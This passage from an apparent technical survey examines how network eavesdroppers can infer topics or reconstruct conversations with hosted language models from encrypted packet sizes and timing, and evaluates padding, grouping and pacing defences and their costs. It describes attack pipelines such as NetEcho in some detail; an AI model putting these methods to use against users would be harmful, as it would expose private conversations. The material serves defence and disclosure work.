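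Defences for prompt caches do not cover these signals. *Mirage* (2026) considers attackers who measure the gaps between their own tokens, but excludes leaks through token counts. Separating customers also does not protect against a network eavesdropper, who sees responses arrive almost when the customer does. Only a speedup that is the same for all text could stay hidden from the eavesdropper.

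## Leakage measured in commercial services and the providers' fixes

In tests of commercial services, encrypted traffic has often revealed the topic of a conversation and sometimes much of its wording. Speculative decoding accounts for only part of this leakage, because most of the attacks also use token lengths, which a streaming service can expose even if it generates one token at a time.

### Reading answers from token lengths

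Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, showed that an eavesdropper could reconstruct some answers from packet sizes alone. If a service sends each token in its own message, the packet's size reveals how many characters the token has. The sentence "I need more details about your rash." has token lengths of 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1, where each length includes any space before the token.

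Many sentences fit the same list of token lengths. Weiss and colleagues counted at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so there are almost 800,000 ways to fill the blanks in "She has a ___ and a ___" with one of each. They trained one language model to turn the token lengths of an answer's first sentence into text, and another to do the same for each later sentence, given the previous one. The attack generated several versions of each sentence and kept the one with the highest confidence score. Training on sample answers from the target assistant also helped, because assistants often reuse phrases.

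The attack accurately reconstructed 27% of answers and inferred the topic of 53%. It worked on traffic from OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. It works without speculative decoding, which can make the attack harder by combining several tokens in one message.

Cloudflare, which hosts models and relays traffic to other companies' models, responded in March 2024 by adding a field of random length, called "p", to every streamed message. Before the change, a packet carrying "Port" was 95 bytes and one carrying "ug" was 93, a difference equal to the two extra characters in "Port". The fix did not require customers to change their software. Cloudflare reproduced the attack on examples the researchers supplied, but found that its accuracy varied widely with other prompts and models.

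### Detecting one topic among many

*Whisper Leak*, which two Microsoft researchers published in November 2025, tests whether an eavesdropper can pick out conversations on one sensitive topic, whether money laundering is legal. The researchers used a language model to write 100 versions of the question and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, once each. They set the temperature to 1.0 and inserted extra spaces into the questions to avoid cached results. They trained classifiers on 80 versions of the target question and tested them on the other 20.

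They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. Flagging more conversations usually raises recall and lowers precision. The area under the curve summarises this trade-off. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing scores about 50% in this test.

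The best classifier reached at least 98% on 13 of the 28 models and more than 97% on 17. (The paper's text reports more than 98% for all 17, but its detailed results do not support this.) The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

These scores may reflect how well the classifiers recognize one question more than how well they recognize a whole topic. Many of the 100 versions, such as "Is money laundering illegal?" and "Is money laundering a crime?", probably produce nearly the same answer. Still, the classifiers did not need identically worded answers. Changing the temperature made no statistically significant difference on GPT-4o, whereas higher temperatures greatly weakened most of the query fingerprinting attacks.

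### Packet size and timing

The researchers also trained classifiers on packet sizes alone and on timing alone. The table shows results for the same type of neural network on six services. The last column gives the paper's estimate of how many tokens each message contained.

| Model and provider | Size only | Timing only | Both | Tokens per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, Mistral | 100.0% | 64.3% | 99.9% | 1.0 |
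| DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek | 99.4% | 62.5% | 99.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 98.3% | 75.4% | 98.2% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, Microsoft | 81.3% | 81.8% | 88.5% | 1.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | 76.3% | 82.4% | 83.1% | 17.7 |

Packet size provided nearly all of the useful information on the first three services, while timing was about as informative as size on the other three. The two GPT-4o mini rows suggest that leakage depends on both the model and how the provider delivers the text.

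Mistral, DeepSeek and OpenAI sent one token per message, so speculative decoding could be visible only in the timing of messages. The strong results from message sizes for these providers are therefore probably due to token lengths, as in the earlier attack.

Speculation may have leaked more than the weaker timing results suggest. The classifiers received the raw gaps between messages and had to detect any groups of tokens from those gaps. Zhang and colleagues first grouped DeepSeek's tokens by iteration, then inferred topics from the counts.

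### Why rare topics are hard to find

As with query fingerprinting, most alarms can be false when the target is rare, even if the classifier is accurate. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is about the target topic, and that a classifier detects 95% of those prompts but also flags 1% of all others. Out of a million prompts, the results would be:

| | About the topic | About something else | Total |
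|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged prompts | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged prompts, or 0.94%, are about the topic.

*Whisper Leak* gives much higher figures for the same ratio. It projects 100% precision at 20% recall for 17 of the 28 models, and at 50% recall for eight of those. An attacker can improve precision by flagging only the clearest cases, but at 20% recall, even 50% precision allows only one false alarm per 50,000 unrelated prompts.

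The test was too small to measure such a rate. The projections match a test set with about 2,343 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. For several models, precision falls from 100% to 10.5% when recall rises to 50%, and one false alarm in that set would produce exactly this drop. The 100% precision therefore means only that the classifier raised no false alarms in a small sample.

With no false alarms in 2,343 questions, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.13%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate and a recall of 20%, precision would be only 1.5%. Showing that the rate is below one in 50,000 would take about 150,000 unrelated questions without a false alarm. Microsoft acknowledges in its account of the attack that the precision figures are projections, limited by the amount and variety of the data.

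The attack can still be useful despite its low precision. In the worked example, a flagged prompt is 94 times as likely to be about the topic as a random one, so an internet provider or a government could use the flags to decide whom to watch more closely. Repeated conversations add evidence. Suppose one user in 10,000 asks about the topic in two separate conversations, the other users never ask about it, and the classifier's errors are independent. If the classifier flags two conversations from the same user, the chance that the user is asking about the topic rises to 47%.

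### Seven kinds of service

Zhang and colleagues designed their attack, NetEcho (October 2025), to recover the user's prompt and the model's answer as well as the topic. They sorted language-model services into seven types according to the software that runs the model, the interface and any existing defences. They considered only one type fully protected, the chatbots that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves. These chatbots grouped and padded their messages so that an eavesdropper saw only packets of several thousand bytes.

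They tested an example of each of the other six types. The table shows how much more token counts and lengths together revealed than counts alone in their test with ten types of contract clause.

| Service | Token counts only | Counts and token lengths |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot | 54.5% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek's API | 53.8% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o's API | 10.1% | 80.7% |
| Chatbot built on GPT-4o | 10.5% | 89.2% |
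| Chatbot built on vLLM, drafts of six tokens | 64.9% | 89.6% |
| vLLM's API, drafts of three tokens | 60.9% | 85.6% |

Token counts alone were informative only on DeepSeek and vLLM, but the lengths revealed the topic on the two GPT-4o systems as well.

The gain from adding token lengths to token counts does not show how much leakage would remain without speculation, because lengths and counts partly reveal the same things. Zhang and colleagues reported no test with lengths alone on the systems that used speculation. However, the token counts from the chatbot built on GPT-4o were uninformative, and it still leaked about as much as the one built on vLLM. Turning off speculation would therefore probably not protect users of a chatbot that still reveals the length of every token.

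### How NetEcho reconstructs a conversation

The attacker first needs sample traffic from the same application. Zhang and colleagues sent about 5,000 prompts each to GPT-4o and vLLM and about 10,000 to DeepSeek, and recorded the prompts, answers and traffic patterns. An attacker who doesn't know which model a service uses may be able to find out from the traffic. Pouryousef and colleagues distinguished ten open models with 97.7% accuracy.

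To attack a new conversation, NetEcho finds the recordings with the most similar traffic. A language model on the attacker's computer then uses them as examples to write a likely answer whose tokens match the observed lengths. For instance, if a packet contains two tokens totaling 11 characters, the software steers the model away from pairs of any other length.

A second model, designed for reasoning, proposes prompts that could have produced this answer. The attacker sends these prompts to the real service and checks which produces traffic most like the victim's. The attacker then adds the best attempts to the recordings and repeats the process up to three times.

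The main experiments cost about $55 in fees for commercial models. Reconstructing 1,200 conversations took around 150 hours of GPU time. In a larger test, with 100 types of legal clause instead of ten, Zhang and colleagues collected 80,000 samples from GPT-4o for about $1,000. They still identified the correct type 92% of the time for the chatbot and 80% for the API.

### What "70% of the information" means

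Zhang and colleagues report that NetEcho recovers an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation. This figure summarises three measures of similarity between the reconstructed text and the original, not the share of facts an attacker learns. The first measure is based on how many character edits would turn one text into the other. The second, ROUGE-1, measures how many words the texts share. The third, cosine similarity, compares numerical representations of their meaning.

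Two texts can score well on all three measures and still differ on the one detail that matters, such as the name of a disease. Medical prompts built from the same template also resemble each other whatever the patient's symptoms. The paper therefore gives scores for the most similar recordings before any reconstruction, for comparison. The table averages the three measures across the six systems.

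| Text | Most similar recordings | After reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Medical prompts | 80% | 83% |
| Medical answers | 57% | 66% |
| Legal prompts | 42% | 53% |
| Legal answers | 63% | 83% |
| Average | 60% | 71% |

The recordings alone accounted for most of the final score. The attack uses the victim's traffic to find similar recordings, so the scores in the first column do not come from guessing. But the paper does not report how well randomly chosen recordings would score, and for medical prompts that score might not be much lower.

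The reported 95% success rate has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues count a conversation as recovered if the average similarity for its prompt and answer is at least 50%. In both tests, the most similar recordings already exceeded this level on average.

The reconstruction of legal answers is stronger evidence. On the vLLM chatbot, the character-level score rose from 0.42 for the recordings to 0.94, so the reconstructed answers were nearly identical to the originals. This case favoured the attacker, who used the same model as the server, Qwen3-32B, to reconstruct the answers. On vLLM's API, which revealed only the combined length of each group of tokens, the score was 0.72. For medical answers, the scores were only 0.48 on the chatbot and 0.33 on the API.

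Longer answers were harder to reconstruct because errors accumulated. *SkillWatermark* (2026) adds that NetEcho's method relies on the structured vocabulary of fields such as medicine and law. Conversations that mix several subjects or include personal stories might be considerably harder to recover.

### Which studies isolate speculation

Studies of commercial services usually measure the combined leakage from all causes, because outsiders cannot see or change how a provider runs its models. The clearest evidence about speculative decoding comes from servers the researchers controlled.

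| Study | Systems | Evidence about speculation |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues | ChatGPT and Copilot | None, since token lengths leak without it |
| Carlini and Nasr | GPT and Claude models | Timing differences with an unknown cause |
| *Whisper Leak* | 28 commercial models | Included with all other causes |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | Open models on the researchers' own server | Included with all other causes |
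| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek, GPT-4o and vLLM | Partly separate, through token counts |
| Wei and colleagues | Research prototypes and vLLM | Separate for three prototypes with known drafters |

A provider could measure how much speculative decoding adds to leakage in its own service by sending the same prompts with speculation on and off and comparing how much an eavesdropper could infer. No provider appears to have published such a test.

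### Disclosures and fixes

The *Whisper Leak* researchers began notifying providers in June 2025 and collected all their published results before any fixes. OpenAI and xAI addressed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers, which the paper does not name, declined to make changes or did not respond.

OpenAI added a field called "obfuscation" containing random text of varying length. Microsoft adopted the same approach for models on its Azure cloud service, and Mistral added a similar field called "p". Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure too low to matter in practice, although a classifier still scored 92.9% with the random text, compared with 97.5% without it.

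According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the padding is on by default, but developers can turn it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network between their application and OpenAI. OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions* describes the same option for a second interface, the Responses API. Zhang and colleagues list OpenAI's API as unpadded, so they probably collected their GPT-4o data before OpenAI added padding. Their results for that API may no longer apply, at least where the padding is on.

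Other companies' services often copy OpenAI's interface, which could help the fix spread. Yandex's API reference *Create a request* listed the same padding option in June 2026, but this does not prove that Yandex pads its messages. However, some services reject requests that contain unfamiliar settings, according to a comment in the code of *async-openai 0.36.0*, a software library for connecting to them. The library therefore leaves the padding option out unless a developer sets it.

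A provider's padding does not extend to chatbots that other companies build on its API, and Zhang and colleagues found that popular software for building these chatbots did not support padding.

Padding the answers also does not protect the user's request. Using the request traffic alone, Pouryousef and colleagues were right 51.7% of the time about which of six kinds of prompt a user had sent, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Requests to summarise a text were easy to recognise because they usually included the text.

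### Services with multi-token prediction in 2026

Whether providers have fixed the leak is least clear for services that use multi-token prediction. Neither DeepSeek's chatbot nor its API padded its messages in Zhang and colleagues' 2025 tests, and *Whisper Leak* does not list DeepSeek among the companies that have made changes. No one appears to have published measurements of traffic from the newer DeepSeek-V4.

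Token counts could remain visible even if DeepSeek adopted OpenAI's random field, because the field disguises the size of each message but not the number of messages in a burst. Random padding would hide the count better if the service sent each iteration's tokens in one message and the padding varied by more than the size of a few tokens.

Independent checks of deployed fixes are also rare. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of the security of hosted language models, including 50 that proposed defences. Researchers had tested defences on production services less than half as often as attacks.

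## Hiding the pattern by padding, grouping and pacing packets

Adding random text to messages, as OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral now do, is one way to disguise a speculation trace. A server can also pad every message to the same size, group tokens from several iterations, mix in messages that carry no text, or send messages at a steady pace. Each defence hides only some features of the traffic.

The table compares the published tests. The figures for LADE, BiLD and REST show the share of the 50 mixed medical questions an eavesdropper could identify at temperature 0.8, where guessing gives 2%. The figures for GPT-4o mini are scores for detecting the money-laundering topic, where guessing gives about 50%.

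| Defence | Tested by | What remains visible | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed padding to 1,024 bytes | Wei and colleagues | Number and timing of messages | LADE 65.6% to 3.2%, BiLD 49.2% to 2%, REST 100% to 2% | 230 times the text bytes |
| Random padding of up to 48 bytes | Wei and colleagues | Blurred sizes, number and timing of messages | LADE 65.6% to 3.6%, BiLD 49.2% to 4.8%, REST 100% to 27.2% | 5.1 to 8.2 times the text bytes |
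| Random text field on Azure | *Whisper Leak* | Blurred sizes, number and timing of messages | GPT-4o mini 97.5% to 92.9% | Not reported |
| Groups of 20 iterations | Wei and colleagues | Size and timing of each group | LADE 65% to 9.2%, BiLD 49.2% to 11.2%, REST 100% to 52% | Text arrives one-twentieth as often |
| Groups of five tokens | *Whisper Leak* | Size and timing of each group | GPT-4o mini 98.2% to 94.8% | A short wait for each group |
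| Injected messages | *Whisper Leak* | Real messages mixed with false ones | GPT-4o mini 98.1% to 93.3% | 2 to 3 times the traffic |
| One message every 10 milliseconds | Carlini and Nasr | Response length, and message sizes unless padded | No attack results | 50% to 300% more data, almost no delay |
| One message every 80 milliseconds | Carlini and Nasr | Response length, and message sizes unless padded | No attack results | Under 10% more data, 4 to 13 milliseconds of delay per token |

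### Padding every message to the same size

Wei and colleagues padded the text from each iteration to 1,024 bytes. They chose this size to allow eight bytes per token for designs that yield up to 128 tokens per iteration. Accuracy fell to between 2% and 4% across all their sets of questions. LADE's 3.2% is 8 correct labels out of 250, compared with about 5 from guessing.

The 230-fold increase overstates how much whole messages grow, because it counts only their text, which implies an average of about 4.5 bytes per message before padding. It leaves out the wrapper because wrappers differ between serving systems. With a 250-byte wrapper, padding would increase the message from about 255 to 1,274 bytes, or five times.

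Most servers could also use much less padding. With a draft length of four, an iteration yields at most five tokens, or about 20 bytes of typical English. A server could pad the text in each message to 64 bytes and hold any excess for the next message. At an acceptance rate of 0.8, the average iteration carries about 13 bytes, so the whole message would grow from 263 to 314 bytes, or 19%. No one appears to have tested this smaller size.

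Padding each token separately does not hide the token counts, and the earlier tests showed that an attacker can identify some questions from those counts alone. Even at temperature 1.0, Wei and colleagues identified about 20% of questions with LADE and 30% with BiLD when every token had the same length. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, padding each token reduced their attack's accuracy only to the level they had achieved with token counts alone. The server has to pad the whole message to hide the counts.

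Fixed padding also leaves the number of messages visible. If the server sends one message per iteration, an eavesdropper can count the iterations. That count depends on the length of the answer and how many drafted tokens the target model accepted. Answers to different medical questions rarely have exactly the same length, so the classifier's accuracy of exactly 2% on REST suggests that it had no information about the number of messages, perhaps because the researchers cut or extended all traces to a common length. An eavesdropper who uses the message count might do better than 2%.

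### Why random padding averages out

Random padding adds less data. Wei and colleagues added between zero and a maximum number of bytes to each message, with every value equally likely. With a maximum of 6 bytes, accuracy on the mixed questions fell to 25.6% for LADE but only to 90.4% for REST. With a maximum of 24 bytes, it fell to 8.4% for LADE and 48% for REST.

At 48 bytes, the attack's accuracy against LADE and BiLD was close to guessing on all sets of questions, at between 3.2% and 5.6%. Against REST, it was still 27.2% on the mixed set and 34.4% on the symptoms set, but it fell from 40% to 8.4% on reworded questions. The padding increased the text bytes by 5 to 8.7 times, but the average addition was 24 bytes, about 9% of a message with a 250-byte wrapper.

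Random padding obscures each message's size but does not remove the information. When the maximum padding is 48 bytes, its standard deviation is about 14 bytes, while an extra token adds only about 4 bytes, so a single message reveals little about its token count. But if an attacker records the same message 50 times, the standard error of the average size falls to 2 bytes. The attacker can then subtract the average padding of 24 bytes to recover the approximate original size.

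Attackers can do this with their own recordings, since they can ask a question as often as they like. They may also see a victim's answer more than once, for example when an automated system sends the same prompt every morning. The active attacker that Carlini and Nasr describe can trigger repeated requests.

Even a single answer gives an attacker many observations. Suppose the attacker knows the exact message sizes for two possible answers, and each message in one answer is 6 bytes longer than its counterpart in the other. Padding of 0 to 48 bytes gives each message 49 possible sizes. Six of these are possible only for the correct answer, so each message has about a 12% chance of ruling out the wrong one. After 50 messages, the chance that the attacker has ruled it out is more than 99%.

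This calculation assumes that the text and trace repeat exactly, as they nearly do at temperature zero, but the tests used temperature 0.8, at which most answers vary. REST's pattern was the most stable of the three, which probably explains why random padding protected it least. The random forest was also not designed to use the limits of the padding range, so the measured accuracies may understate what an attacker could learn at low temperature.

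The result for Azure also fits this explanation. *Whisper Leak* attributes the remaining leakage partly to timing and partly to the cumulative size of the messages. Padding each of 100 messages with 0 to 48 bytes would add 2,400 bytes on average, with a standard deviation of only 141 bytes. If two answers differ by 500 bytes in total, this padding would not hide the difference well.

### Grouping tokens from several iterations

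A server can hold back tokens and send those from several iterations in one message, which reveals only their total number. With four-token drafts, the separate counts from 20 iterations can carry at most 46 bits of information. Their sum has 81 possible values, from 20 to 100, so it can carry at most 6.3 bits.

Wei and colleagues tested groups of 3 to 20 iterations. With groups of 20, accuracy on known questions fell to 9.2% for LADE and 11.2% for BiLD, but only to 52% for REST. On reworded questions, accuracy fell from 14% to 5.2% for LADE, from 20% to 4% for BiLD and from 40% to 17.6% for REST.

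Grouping adds no padding and saves data because several iterations share one wrapper, but it makes the text appear in bursts. At the speed of Ruiz's vLLM benchmark, a group of 20 iterations would deliver about 57 tokens every 1.2 seconds. Much larger groups would amount to turning streaming off.

Smaller groups protected some services much better than others. *Whisper Leak* simulated grouping by combining packets in recorded traffic. It concluded that groups of five tokens removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, but GPT-4o mini's score fell by only 3.5 percentage points, and the paper could not explain why.

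Services that already grouped tokens were not necessarily safe either. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models sent an average of 4.4 tokens per message, and the best classifiers still scored at least 99%. Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens per message, nearly as many as in the 20-iteration example above, and the best classifier scored 83.5%. These scores measure how well a classifier detects one topic, which is easier than choosing among 50 questions.

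A server could instead put the same number of tokens in every message. If it waited for eight tokens each time and carried any extras over to the next message, an eavesdropper would learn nothing from the token count. But predictable text would fill a message in about two iterations, while unpredictable text could take eight, so the pattern would show up in the time between messages. The eavesdropper's task would still be harder, because delays elsewhere on the server and network also affect that timing.

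### Adding messages without text

The server can inject extra messages at random intervals, with sizes similar to those of real ones, and the user's software discards them. *Whisper Leak* favours this over sending messages at a constant rate because users do not have to wait longer for tokens.

In a simulation that increased traffic by two to three times, injection lowered the classifier's score for GPT-4o mini by 4.8 points. The effect on other services varied widely. When the classifier used only message sizes, its score fell from 90.0% to 72.1% for Grok 3 mini and from 87.8% to 70.8% for DeepSeek-R1 on Azure, but rose from 81.0% to 81.7% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the classifier used only timing, injection lowered its score by at most about 8 points.

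Zhang and colleagues simulated a similar defence by inserting copies of real packets at random positions. Adding up to 20% more packets reduced accuracy by only about two percentage points on average, but adding more than that reduced it much further on some systems. For legal text from DeepSeek's API, accuracy was 93.9% with 20% extra packets, 23.7% with 50% and 12.2% with 100%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

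For the chatbot built on GPT-4o, accuracy on the same task was still 90.1% with 50% extra packets and fell to 38.6% only when the number of packets doubled. Some results were also erratic, such as accuracy on medical text from the vLLM chatbot, which was 68.8% with 1% extra packets but 94.0% with 5%. Small differences between these figures therefore mean little. An operator would have to test injection on its own service before relying on it.

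### Splitting packets and sending at a constant rate

Wei and colleagues also suggest packet splitting, in which the server sends each token in its own packet and spreads the packets over the time until the next iteration ends. An eavesdropper could still recover the trace by counting the packets in each interval, so the server also has to limit how many it sends per iteration and carry the rest over.

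With a limit of three, the weather example's trace of (3, 5, 1) would become (3, 3, 3). The server would hold two of the five tokens from the second iteration and send them with the one token from the third. But if the fourth iteration also yielded one token, the server would have only that token to send, and the shortfall would be visible. A higher limit would cause more shortfalls, while a lower one would delay more text. Wei and colleagues did not test packet splitting, but they suggest that future drafting methods could include this kind of traffic shaping.

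A server can hide the gaps between messages by sending them at a constant rate. In Carlini and Nasr's proposed version, it sends one message at every tick of a clock. If no token is ready, it sends an empty message, and if several are ready, it sends one and keeps the others for later ticks. An eavesdropper then sees evenly spaced messages whatever the acceptance rate.

Carlini and Nasr estimated the overhead of constant-rate sending from GPT-4o's response times in different languages. Sending a message every 10 milliseconds added almost no delay but increased data by 50% to 300%. Sending one every 80 milliseconds increased data by less than 10% but added 4 to 13 milliseconds of delay per token. They argue that the defence is more practical for language models than for ordinary web traffic because the fastest and slowest tokens usually differ little in timing.

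These figures are hard to reconcile if all messages have the same size. A stream that fills 90% of the slots at 80 milliseconds would fill only about 11% of them at 10 milliseconds, and the number of messages would increase by nearly 800%. A faster stream would match the 10-millisecond figures, but a server limited to one token every 80 milliseconds could not keep up, and the delay would grow with every token. One possible explanation is that the estimate used smaller empty messages.

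Empty and real messages all need to be the same size, however, or an eavesdropper could ignore the empty ones and see the original gaps. Varying sizes would also reveal token lengths and make a message with several tokens stand out, as happened in Carlini and Nasr's test on Claude 3. If every message were 300 bytes, sending one every 10 milliseconds would use 30 kilobytes per second, which is little for a home internet connection but adds up for a provider with many users.

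The operator also has to set the pace in advance. If the server sped up for predictable answers and slowed down for others, the pace would reveal the average acceptance rate. When the messages stopped would also reveal the answer's length, unless the server kept sending empty messages up to some standard length. The pace affects how long an answer takes and how much of the speedup from speculative decoding reaches the user, which the next section examines.

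Hiding everything about an answer is therefore much harder than hiding its token counts. Soleimani and colleagues define this goal as indistinguishability, a cryptographic standard under which an observer cannot tell which of two conversations produced the traffic. A server that sent messages of constant size at a constant rate for a constant duration would meet this standard against an eavesdropper who sees only those messages, but padding or grouping alone would not be enough.

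### Lessons from web traffic and defences from 2026

*Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) reviews similar defences against website fingerprinting, which identifies the sites someone visits from encrypted traffic. BuFLO, which sends packets at a fixed rate, more than doubled the amount of data sent. Lower-overhead defences often changed only one feature of the traffic, such as packet size. When researchers tested nine supposedly efficient defences against newer deep-learning classifiers, most protected less well than their designers had reported.

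The results on language models suggest the same problem. Pouryousef and colleagues, whose classifier combined 168 measurements of each interaction, argue that a defence has to change the whole traffic profile, because an attacker can otherwise use the features it doesn't change. They leave tests of padding, grouping and other shaping to future work.

*Structural Decomposability* also describes two intermediate approaches. Palette groups websites with similar traffic and gives every site in a group the same traffic pattern. A chatbot with a fixed list of questions could do this with its answers, so an eavesdropper would learn only which group an answer was in. NetShaper limits leakage using differential privacy, a mathematical bound on how much the observed traffic can depend on the hidden data. It adjusts the amount and timing of traffic at regular intervals, and the operator can reduce the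 overhead by accepting a looser bound. Neither approach appears to have a published test on speculative decoding.

*Mirage*, a November 2026 defence for prompt caches, shows how hiding one signal can create another. If a server disguised a cache hit by delaying only the first token, the model would keep generating during the delay, and the accumulated tokens would then arrive in a burst. A server that normally produced a token every 20 milliseconds and held the first for 100 milliseconds would have about five extra tokens waiting. Mirage avoids the burst by delaying the entire stream by the same amount. This preserves the gaps between tokens, so it also leaves the speculation trace in place.

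### How an application can undo a provider's padding

These defences work only on the connection where the server applies them. For example, if a hospital's web server receives a padded response from Cloudflare, it decrypts the response and discards the padding. It then sends the patient a new message whose size again depends on the text.

This is why Zhang and colleagues could still attack their vLLM chatbot from the user's side, even though they had added padding to the server behind it. Developers cannot always add their own padding, because unfamiliar fields in a standard response format can break other software.

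A proxy or application can undo the other defences too, by splitting groups into single tokens or discarding the empty messages in a constant-rate stream. To protect the patient, the hospital has to shape the traffic at the last server before the patient's device.

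## How much speed privacy costs

Speculative decoding can make each user's response faster, raise the number of tokens a server produces per second, and lower the cost of each token. Users lose some of that speed when the server delays delivery to hide the speculation trace. The server can keep its higher throughput and lower costs, because it finishes the response early and stores the text until it is time to send it.

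### Latency, throughput and cost

Barrow illustrates the difference between latency and throughput with a chip that can process five tokens per run before extra tokens slow it down. An operator can use that capacity to give five users one token each, or to check a four-token draft for one user. The first option produces five tokens per run but doesn't speed up anyone's response. The second can advance one user's response by five tokens per run, but it produces fewer whenever the target model rejects part of the draft.

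Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *Only Accepted Tokens Count*, measured the effects of speculation and batching on 11 models. When a server handled one request at a time, speculation shortened the average gap between tokens by a factor of 1.3 to 4.3. Batching 32 requests without speculation lengthened each user's gap by 9% to 34% on dense models, which use all their weights for every token. On mixture-of-experts models, the same batching made the gap 2.5 to 4 times as long.

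Speculative decoding also saved energy. With one request, the best drafter for each model cut the graphics processor's energy use per token by a median of 54%. The saving usually shrank as batches grew, because batching already spreads the energy used to read the weights over many tokens. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 56% with one request to 19% with 64. But the saving grew for a few mixture-of-experts models, including Qwen3-Coder-30B, where it rose from 32% to 51%.

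Delaying delivery does not undo these savings. The server needs only about 1,200 bytes to store a 300-token answer. Once the model has finished, the server can free the much larger block of memory that held the conversation's intermediate results and start another request. The main waste occurs when a user stops a response halfway, because the server may already have generated text that it will never send.

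Most people read about four words per second, so they would hardly notice whether text arrived at 30 or 90 tokens per second. The difference would matter when a program needs the complete answer before its next step, or when someone is waiting for a reasoning model to finish thinking. Some operators also promise a maximum gap between tokens. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 could not meet a limit of 25 milliseconds without speculation at any batch size, but met it with speculation. Releasing its tokens every 30 milliseconds to hide the trace would exceed that limit.

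### A worked example of pacing

The times in this example are invented. Suppose ordinary generation takes 30 milliseconds per token, and an iteration with a four-token draft takes 36. Under the constant-rate formula, an iteration yields an average of 3.36 tokens for predictable text with an acceptance rate of 0.8, and 1.94 for unpredictable text with a rate of 0.5. The server therefore needs 10.7 milliseconds per token for the predictable text and 18.6 for the unpredictable text.

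The table shows how long a 300-token answer takes to arrive, excluding prompt processing. In the paced versions, all packets are the same size, and the server sends a dummy packet whenever no token is ready.

| Delivery | Predictable answer (α = 0.8) | Unpredictable answer (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No speculation | 9.0 s | 9.0 s |
| Speculation, sent as soon as ready | 3.2 s | 5.6 s |
| Speculation, one token every 36 ms | 10.8 s | 10.8 s |
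| Speculation, one token every 20 ms | 6.0 s | 6.0 s |
| Speculation, one token every 12 ms | 3.6 s | 5.6 s |

Releasing one token every 36 milliseconds hides the pattern completely. Every iteration yields at least one token, so the server always has a token to send and needs no dummy packets. But the user waits longer than without speculation. Only the operator still benefits from speculation, because the server finishes generating the predictable answer after 3.2 seconds, when 211 tokens are still waiting to be sent.

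With one packet every 12 milliseconds, the user keeps most of the speed. The predictable answer arrives 0.4 seconds later than it would without pacing. The unpredictable answer is hardly delayed, but the server cannot fill every slot, so about 164 of the 464 packets are dummies. An eavesdropper cannot tell them from real ones. The stream still lasts two seconds longer than the predictable answer's, so its total duration reveals something about the text.

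Sending one token every 20 milliseconds makes both answers take about 6 seconds, a third less than without speculation. Chance runs of rejected drafts would sometimes empty the buffer, but they would delay the end of the unpredictable answer by no more than about a tenth of a second on average. Text that is even harder to draft is a larger problem. At an acceptance rate of 0.3, the server needs 25.3 milliseconds per token, so an answer of the same length would take 7.6 seconds and stand out. At any pace faster than one token per iteration, there is some possible text that the server cannot deliver on time.

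An operator must therefore decide how much text may miss the schedule. *Mirage* makes a similar choice when it hides cache hits. It holds back the first token until a minimum time has passed, which is long enough to cover about 97% of requests that find nothing in the cache. In its tests, methods that added less delay by trying to imitate the normal spread of delays left differences that an attacker could still exploit.

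### What the total duration reveals

The duration of a paced stream depends on the answer's length and its predictability. At 12 milliseconds per packet, 300 unpredictable tokens take as long as 464 predictable ones. An eavesdropper who sees only the duration cannot separate length from predictability, but one who has recorded the durations for a list of known questions does not need to, because the same question will usually produce a similar duration.

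*Time Will Tell* shows that an attacker can estimate the number of tokens in an answer when the server sends it all at once. The attacker knows the sizes of the encrypted request and response and the time between them. Because a model generates tokens one after another, answers with more tokens take longer. For the three open translation models in the study, the correlation between response time and token count was at least 0.989.

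With the server in Oregon and the client in Ohio, the researchers used this estimate and the sizes to identify the target language of a user's translations. After 50 translations by the same user, average precision was 75.8% to 83.2%, depending on the model. One model had nine possible target languages and the other two had 12. In a test on one of the models with exact token counts, precision rose from 48% after one translation to 82.5% after 50.

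The researchers also attacked models that answered a question with one of two labels and then explained the choice. Explanations for one label tended to be longer, so the response time could reveal the label. On GPT-4o, the correlation between time and token count was only 0.37. The researchers list speculative decoding, changes in server load and network conditions as possible reasons. They reduced the effect of changing conditions by measuring the current speed with their own requests every minute, and the attack still succeeded about three quarters of the time.

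Speculation can therefore make an answer's length harder to estimate from its duration. But it also makes the duration depend on the content in a new way, and pacing at 12 milliseconds removes only part of that dependence.

### Rounding durations up

A server can hide small differences in duration by extending every stream to the next of a few fixed lengths. If those lengths were multiples of six seconds, both answers in the example would produce six seconds of traffic. At one packet every 12 milliseconds, that is 500 packets for 300 tokens. If each packet were 300 bytes, the stream would use 150 kilobytes.

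For a streamed answer, the dummy packets use extra bandwidth without delaying the text. The user still has the complete predictable answer after 3.6 seconds. The marker that ends it is encrypted, so only the user's software can tell that the remaining packets are dummies. However, the user's next request could reveal when the answer really ended, so a program that would otherwise send that request immediately would have to wait until the dummy traffic stopped.

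If the server sends the whole answer at once, it has to hold the answer until the end of the step. Both answers would then arrive after six seconds. That is still faster than the nine seconds needed to generate them without speculation, but the user would see nothing for those six seconds.

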